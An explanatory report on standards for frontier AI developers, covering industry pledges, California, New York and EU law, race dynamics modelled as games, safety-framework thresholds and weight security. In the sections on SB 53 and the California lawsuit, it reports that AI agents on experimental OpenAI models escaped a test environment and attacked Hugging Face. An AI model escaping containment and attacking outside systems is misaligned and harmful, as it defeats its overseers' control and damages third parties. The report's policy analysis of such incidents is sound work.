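# Standards for frontier AI developers: what responsible scaling would require in practice

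## What a standard for AI developers is, and why it is hard to keep alone

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed standards for how these developers should test models before release, use and report computing power, obtain data, and treat the people who prepare that data. The phrase "responsible scaling" comes from Anthropic, which published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It means that a company should base its precautions on what its models can do, and strengthen them before continuing work on models with more dangerous abilities.

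### How a frontier model comes about

Developers build a model in stages that overlap and repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It describes roughly the following sequence.

The company and its contractors first gather an immense number of training examples, largely from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that software can read. The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the training software adjusts them whenever the model predicts an example badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit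 for any particular use.

Further training, or post-training, needs less computing power and much more human work. People write sample answers or mark which of two outputs is better, and the software rewards the model for outputs like the preferred ones. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the human judge. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests measure usefulness, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.

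The company then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests, and deploys it. The first users may be its own employees. This internal deployment can happen before a public release or without one, and outsiders know little about it. To release the model publicly, the company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it monitor how people use the model and repair or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. This helps researchers and smaller firms a good deal, but the company cannot recall published weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

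### Four questions to put to any promise

A company can make a promise about any of these stages. Whether the promise amounts to a standard depends on whether a reader can find in it the answers to four questions:

1. What must the company do or measure?
2. What evidence shows that it did so?
3. Who checks that evidence?
4. What follows if the company fell short?

The promise "we test our models for safety" does not specify a danger, a test, a version of the model or a date. A company could keep it by having one employee spend an afternoon typing rude questions into a half-finished model. Outsiders could not show that the company had broken the promise, and the company would face no consequences if they did.

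A precise version could run like this:

> Before we release a model, or let our staff use it widely, we will test whether it can help a novice produce a known biological weapon. We will test the version we mean to use, with its safeguards switched off, and state beforehand which score would rule out the danger. We will publish the number of questions, the scoring method and the scores of human experts. An outside evaluator who has seen the unpublished results will confirm our account. If the score does not rule out the danger, we will hold the model back until the evaluator agrees that our safeguards are adequate. If we break this promise, the evaluator may say so publicly and our customers may cancel their contracts.

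Several of these details follow *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts. The clause about safeguards matters because a company that tests a model only with its refusals in place can make it look less dangerous than it will be once users get around them. Because the criteria are specific, outsiders can use them to assess a company's reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does this for three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. But the criteria concern only evidence. A company could score well by reporting a weak test perfectly, and none of the criteria requires it to act on a bad result.

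ISO, the international standards organisation, distinguishes between assessment by the supplier, by the customer and by an independent party. Customers of frontier AI are rarely equipped to do this assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would help them only to a limited extent, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also argues that the record of other industries gives outsiders good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". It therefore recommends independent auditors with access to non-public information.

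### Policies, pledges, technical standards and laws

The same requirement can bind a company tightly or hardly at all, depending on who wrote it and who can enforce it.

A company's own policy is the quickest to write and the easiest to change. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. Each developer chose what to include. All twelve described some form of accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, often with a government as host. Sixteen did so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. A signatory can then hold its rivals to the pledge, though no court will enforce the pledge itself.

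"Technical standard" has a narrower meaning. Electropedia (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for repeated use. Consensus takes time: ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, and a frontier developer may release several models in that period. The benefit is that an independent body can certify that a company complies, though the certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work in general. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that its drafters did not design it for the European Union's duties on makers of general-purpose models, which include copyright compliance and, for the riskiest models, adversarial testing. *Open Problems in Frontier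 AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk-management methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited.

Only a law can bind a company that doesn't want to take part, but a law can also make a company's own policy binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company still decides much of what the framework says, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. A company can therefore lower its risk of a breach by writing a vaguer framework.

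### Why each company speeds up

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are building similar models. Each can either be cautious, testing thoroughly and delaying release if the results are bad, or be fast. The numbers show how good the outcome is for each company, with Alpha's listed first. Higher is better.

| | Beta is cautious | Beta is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alpha is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

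If Beta is cautious, Alpha gets 3 points by being cautious and 4 by moving fast and reaching customers first. If Beta is fast, Alpha gets 1 point by being cautious and 2 by being fast. Alpha therefore gains a point from speed whatever Beta does. Beta faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the general version for AI companies as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each has reason not to.

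Alpha has a reason to speed up even if it trusts Beta completely to be cautious. Let *p* be the probability Alpha assigns to Beta being cautious. Caution is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to Alpha, and speed is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Speed is worth one point more for every value of *p*.

A shared rule that penalizes going fast by 2 points lowers Alpha's 4 to 2 and its 2 to 0, so caution scores higher in both columns. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If an inspector catches only one offender in four, the expected penalty is half a point and going fast scores higher again. For a penalty of 2 to make caution the better choice, the chance of detection has to exceed one half.

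Repeated dealings can partly replace a fine. Suppose each company stays cautious only as long as the other does. By speeding up, Alpha gains one point now and loses one in every later round, which benefits Alpha only if it values the next round less than half as much as the present one. This deterrent depends on Beta noticing. If Alpha can hide its speed for two rounds, the threshold rises from a half to about seven-tenths, so even a fairly patient company will cheat. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much fuller model, where mutual restraint becomes harder the longer a company can keep new capabilities internal and unseen, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

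Reputation can also change the payoffs. If customers avoid a company that has undercut a careful rival, Alpha's 4 might fall to 2.5. Each company then does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is caution or speed. This is the Stag Hunt, and in it trust does matter. With these numbers, Alpha should be cautious if it thinks the chance that Beta will be cautious is above two-thirds. *GT-HarmBench*, a set of test scenarios built on game theory, makes the same distinction, matching races for capability with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practice with the Stag Hunt (*GT-HarmBench*, 2026). A large part of a standard's purpose is to move companies from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt.

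It is doubtful how far reputation can do this for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, as Askell and colleagues note, and waiting for failures leaves the public exposed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen developers on what they disclose, hints at the problem. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers' interpretation is that these companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Transparency is not the same as safety, but companies compete for a good reputation in both.

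Other industries have avoided this kind of race, mostly with outside help. Askell and colleagues credit regulation, liability and market pressure with preventing one in pharmaceuticals. They also compare self-regulation in the US nuclear and chemical industries. Observers generally rate the nuclear industry's scheme higher, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions. AI companies may not be free to write a shared rule by themselves. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might stop them from agreeing to a pause. Critics fear that a rule written by governments would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

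Competitive pressure also affects companies' own policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between measuring a model's risk against a fixed baseline and measuring only what the model adds to the risk already in the world. A fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose rivals are laxer, but measuring only the added risk can lead to "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless compared with the one before.

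### How far to believe the table

The table assumes a reward for being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also note that real companies choose degrees of caution and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word. The table also assumes that both companies prefer joint caution to joint speed. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each in a round, while two safe players earn only 1 each. The dilemma comes from the risk that builds up over the rounds. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint caution is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

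Models of the race between developers disagree about whether a large enough shared danger would slow everybody down without a rule. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that strikes all the racers alike drops out of each one's comparison between moving and waiting, so it restrains nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger grows with the gap between the most advanced AI model and the state of safety work, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, that racing and restraint are both possible at middling risk, and that restraint wins when the risk is high. Whether the danger restrains a company therefore depends on whether the company believes that its own restraint makes it safer. That is easier to believe with one rival than with ten, and Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. Those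 firms also know how large the risk is, which no real company does. Insiders who spoke to Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) thought that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long held a more hopeful view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim of showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Amodei calls this a race to the top. On this view, caution need not leave Alpha with the 1 shown in the table. If careful work attracts customers and good staff, the payoff to caution rises, and Beta copies Alpha out of self-interest. Alpha's example may also make it harder for others to avoid precautions. Once Alpha has adopted a precaution and prospered, rivals can no longer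 call it impractical, and legislators have a working practice to copy.

The argument depends on whether caution attracts customers and whether rivals can see a precaution well enough to copy it. It is most plausible for measures that are cheap and visible, and weakest where caution means giving up a lead. Amodei's plan reflects this. Anthropic commits on its own to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Amodei would limit the rate of progress through agreement among companies, with government support, and eventually among countries.

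### Why pay and data belong here too

The reasoning in the two-company table also applies to harms that are not catastrophic. A company that pays its data workers properly or licenses the books it trains on bears a cost that its rival avoids, and much of the harm the rival causes falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Wan and colleagues accordingly treat data, the labour behind it and computing power as parts of one supply chain, and ask companies how they pay for licensed data and what instructions they give to data workers.

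Companies' safety frameworks mostly leave these subjects out deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum reserves such frameworks for harms that are severe, large in scale and potentially irreversible. That is reasonable, because a framework's strongest measure is to stop developing a model, which is not a suitable way to settle a wage dispute. Pay and data are better handled by other instruments, such as contract clauses or labour laws, and the four questions apply equally well to those. These subjects do partly overlap with safety. Post-training relies on human judgements about which answers are acceptable, so hurried or badly instructed reviewers could plausibly weaken a model's safeguards. Outsiders currently have little information with which to assess this, since training data was among the subjects on which the thirteen companies in the index disclosed least.

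## Finding out which laws and pledges apply

A developer's first task is to list the pledges it has made and the laws that bind it, since both limit what its own policy can say. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, have each joined four international or White House pledges since 2023, in addition to the White House accord of September 2026, and they sell models in places with three different sets of rules. For each pledge or law, the developer needs to know whether it applies, from what date, who can enforce it and what the penalty for a breach would be.

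### Four joint pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration, which are set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming). They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each model can do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

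The pledge's scope is harder to determine than its commitments. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every serious model since then. If the frontier moves, those commitments don't cover a new model that is slightly behind the leader's. Either reading is defensible, and the pledge appointed nobody to choose between them. The red-teaming and reporting commitments also concern public releases, so neither covers a model that a company uses only internally.

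Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it accurately and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge. The pledge did have one quick result that anyone could check. Five days after the companies promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum.

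The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations would count. The state laws described below cover only some of those issues, so a careful signatory should assume that the commitments still apply.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 filled the largest gap. The first sixteen signatories included Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies as well as the main American ones, and Nvidia was among the four that joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Unlike the 2023 text, the Seoul commitments link a test result to a decision. But each company sets its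 own level, and the commitments create no inspector or penalty. The companies also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in the process. By METR's count, only twelve developers had a published framework ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the twenty signatories did not have one.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements. A day later, the version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also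 added "verification" to the areas in which the signatories want urgent results. A developer relying on a copy saved on the first day would therefore have an outdated text.

Developers who signed the Paris Call must disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes beyond the 2023 pledge. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that continuing to refuse it is consistent with its existing practices. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which adds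 little in countries without such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Dumfries House Principles are the newest of the four and the least like a rule. King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions on international affairs, led confidential talks that produced ten principles on 4 December. They call for prudence at the frontier and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. They also call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

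It is unclear who is bound by the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants from these companies and Amazon who contributed to the work, and states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. A developer should find out whether anyone signed on its behalf before it advertises its support. It would also find it difficult to prove to a sceptical customer that its models are "safe, honest and transparent by design", a phrase from the principles.

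### Three laws

The three laws that matter most to frontier developers differ widely in the size of their penalties.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers of models above a compute cut-off, with most duties reserved for those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for models posing "systemic risk" |
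| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
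| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with stricter rules in preparation | Not yet in force | In force, though models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

**California.** SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about certain incidents and about risks from internal use. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier one, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a release from his office, described the expanded bill as a transparency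 requirement for the largest AI companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill before Newsom signed it.

California's SB 53 did badly in its first serious test. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack to fall below the law's reporting threshold, and that Wiener now thinks the original draft was the better choice. One of the law's definitions may explain the state's view. It makes loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and an attack on computer systems may cause neither.

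California has been tightening its rules since then, so a developer that last studied them in January would now be out of date. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). That month he also signed SB 813, which the Manteca Bulletin describes as a framework for independent assessments (*Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). On 18 November the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In early December the attorney general and a state senator put forward a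 bill that would add "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text close to California's law. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law.

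The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, regardless of its location or revenue. All such companies have duties concerning documentation and training data. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties, including a safety framework that the company sends to the AI Office. Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

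The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions during their first year. It now can, and its maximum fines are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or €600 million. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. California could fine the €20 billion company at most $1 million for each violation, which is one per cent or less of the cost of developing a leading model. By the reasoning of the two-company table, a fine of that size will hardly change a decision to release early. SB 53 probably has more effect by forcing companies to publish documents that other people can use against them.

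### Why a company may keep two safety documents

A company can lower its risk of breaching SB 53 by making its framework vaguer or by putting its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice.

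Which document contains a promise matters as much as the promise's wording. Suppose a developer promises to delay a release if a model fails a certain biological test. If the promise is in the compliance framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the company releases the model anyway. The company can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. If the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, SB 53 does not require the company to follow it or explain a revision.

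Companies have a respectable argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework. If there were only one document, lawyers would probably remove anything the company was not certain of achieving, and the public would no longer see its more demanding aims. The danger is that journalists and customers read the ambitious policy when only the more modest framework is binding. An outsider can check for this by listing every commitment of the form "if this happens, we will do that" in the voluntary policy and looking for each one in the framework. Any that are missing are commitments the company has chosen not to be held to under SB 53. A well-run company would publish this comparison itself.

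### What a public promise can cost

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because companies that advertise their safety practices are making statements to customers. US federal law prohibits deceptive commercial practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices.

If a developer tells customers that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and then releases one without that testing, a regulator can compare the statement with the release record. A company that openly withdraws a sincere promise is in a stronger position than one that quietly stops keeping it, because customers who have read the withdrawal are no longer misled.

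The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal rule, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 over possible consumer-protection violations, and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), that the commission sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse a company of wrongdoing. Even if the commission finds deception, it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can obtain an order against the company, which then faces fines if it breaks that order.

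California's attorney general has gone further and sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

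On the complaint's first page, the attorney general, who also enforces SB 53, cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance as the legal basis. The unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the total could reach $250 million. Under a nuisance claim, a court can also order the company to remove the danger, which may worry a developer more than a fine.

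A developer that signs the Paris Call and publicises it has made statements that a regulator can later quote, while a rival that refuses to sign has not. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The sensible precaution is to have one person check each public safety claim against a record showing that it is true, and keep checking for as long as the claim remains on the website.

### Washington and the states

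The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, and politicians disagree about whether the states should pass their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

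On safety itself, the administration has preferred voluntary measures to mandates. Trump's June 2026 order asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models but stopped well short of a mandatory regime, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. A Senate bill for mandatory reviews stalled on 29 September 2026, the same day as the voluntary White House accord.

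The next attempt to override state AI laws will probably come in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. Members of both parties have released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, but nobody has formally introduced it. The draft would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements on testing and controlling AI development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

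Companies fairly complain that state laws could require fifty versions of one report on the same model, which would make nobody safer. So far this is mostly a future problem, because New York moved its text towards California's. A strong federal standard would be an improvement because it would also cover developers' work in states that have no law, but a weak one would remove duties that already bind companies and prevent states from closing the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Three years of that is long enough for several generations of models. A developer planning for 2027 should assume that the state laws will stand. Preparing for laws that Congress then overrides would mean some unnecessary paperwork, but failing to prepare for laws that stay in force would put the company in breach.

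### The case for and against binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is still that they apply to unwilling companies. Google and Meta could decline the Paris Call, but they have to comply with SB 53. Some people in the industry now call for such rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, Newsweek reported. Amodei has published legislative principles along similar lines.

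Critics reply that legislators write rules for current technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with companies designing their own precautions and the state checking their claims. It also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

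The Hugging Face attack supports both camps. Legislators wrote a definition that missed the first dramatic case, as the critics would have predicted. But it missed the case because it was narrow, and a vaguer or voluntary rule would not obviously have caught more. A reasonable compromise is for the legislature to set the duty and the penalty in law and let an agency update the technical details. California now seems to be heading roughly in that direction. This only works if the agency can hire people who understand the models, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it oversees, which pay very well.

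Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for everyone else. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.025 per cent at one earning $20 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals more, so their requests for stricter regulation, such as OpenAI's in August, deserve some suspicion even when the proposal is good.

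California's revenue limit addresses this objection by exempting smaller firms from most of the duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with rich investors and hardly any customers could train a model as capable as the leading developers' models, and SB 53 would not require it to have a safety framework.

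## Writing a safety framework: thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping

SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments all call for a developer to have a safety framework but leave most of its contents to the developer. The core of a framework is a list of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. To write a framework, a company chooses which harms to cover, sets a threshold for each, finds tests that give warning before a model reaches it, and decides which safeguards are required at that point. The company must also name who makes the decisions and specify what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

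Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

### Choosing the harms

When OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in 2025, it decided to track a harm only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It defined "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which its 2023 version had covered, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework a few months later.

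A safety framework is triggered only by the harms its thresholds cover. Anthropic's has four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive work, and automated research. None covers users who carry out cyberattacks with a model's help, although both rivals' frameworks do. Anthropic deals with other misuse in its usage policy, but that policy has no threshold at which development would have to wait.

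### One threshold, from wording to decision

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's threshold is similar but compares models with the tools a novice could have used in 2021. A fixed baseline avoids the "risk creep" described earlier.

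The company still has to define "significantly" in a way that a tester can measure. It might decide, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest laboratory steps by at least 10 percentage points, compared with web search alone.

The company begins with written knowledge tests, which take days. If the model scores far below human experts, the company can reasonably stop there. If the model matches them, the company still doesn't know whether it could help a novice, because knowing the answers and guiding a beginner through laboratory work are different abilities. So the company runs a trial in which 40 novices work with the model and 40 others have only web search. In the first group 14 succeed (35 per cent), and in the second 8 succeed (20 per cent). The difference of 15 percentage points is above the threshold,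 but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +34 points. The model may be no help at all, or it may more than double a novice's chances. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many novices and probably several more months.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, the company's obligations depend on the standard of proof in its framework. If the framework requires safeguards unless the evidence rules the danger out, the company must apply them, but if it requires them only once the evidence proves the danger, the company can release the model without them.

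Anthropic ran into this problem in biology, and described it as a "zone of ambiguity" when explaining the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In these cases Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway.

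A good framework also leaves a margin between the point where tests give warning and the point where a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and for tests sensitive enough to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model could not in theory go from safe to dangerous between two rounds of testing. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to want a larger margin.

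Suppose the company in the example decides to apply safeguards. For a biological threshold, these usually include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic adds controlled exemptions for trusted researchers, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and monitoring for new methods of attack. If the classifiers still let too much through a week before launch, somebody needs the authority to postpone it. The three companies' frameworks differ most in how they handle that decision.

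| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices, beyond the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Warning | A reasoned argument from all the evidence, with a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper studies where needed | Early-warning tests with alert levels set below the threshold |
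| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| If safeguards are not ready | A firm duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | No deployment at the "High" level; at "Critical", safeguards are due during development too | A response plan, which may include a hold on deployment or development |

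In all three companies, the people who decide work for the company or sit on its internal bodies. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must also approve the risk report.

### Protecting the weights

Classifiers and monitoring run on the company's own computers, so a thief who copies the weights leaves them all behind. A framework therefore needs a security standard as well as rules for deployment. Most developers borrow the scale that RAND, a research institute, published in 2024. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a company should be able to stop:

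- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations

Much of the practical work is limiting how many people and programs can reach the weights, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and restricting how fast data can leave the building. Slowing transfers gives the company time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 23 days at one megabyte per second.

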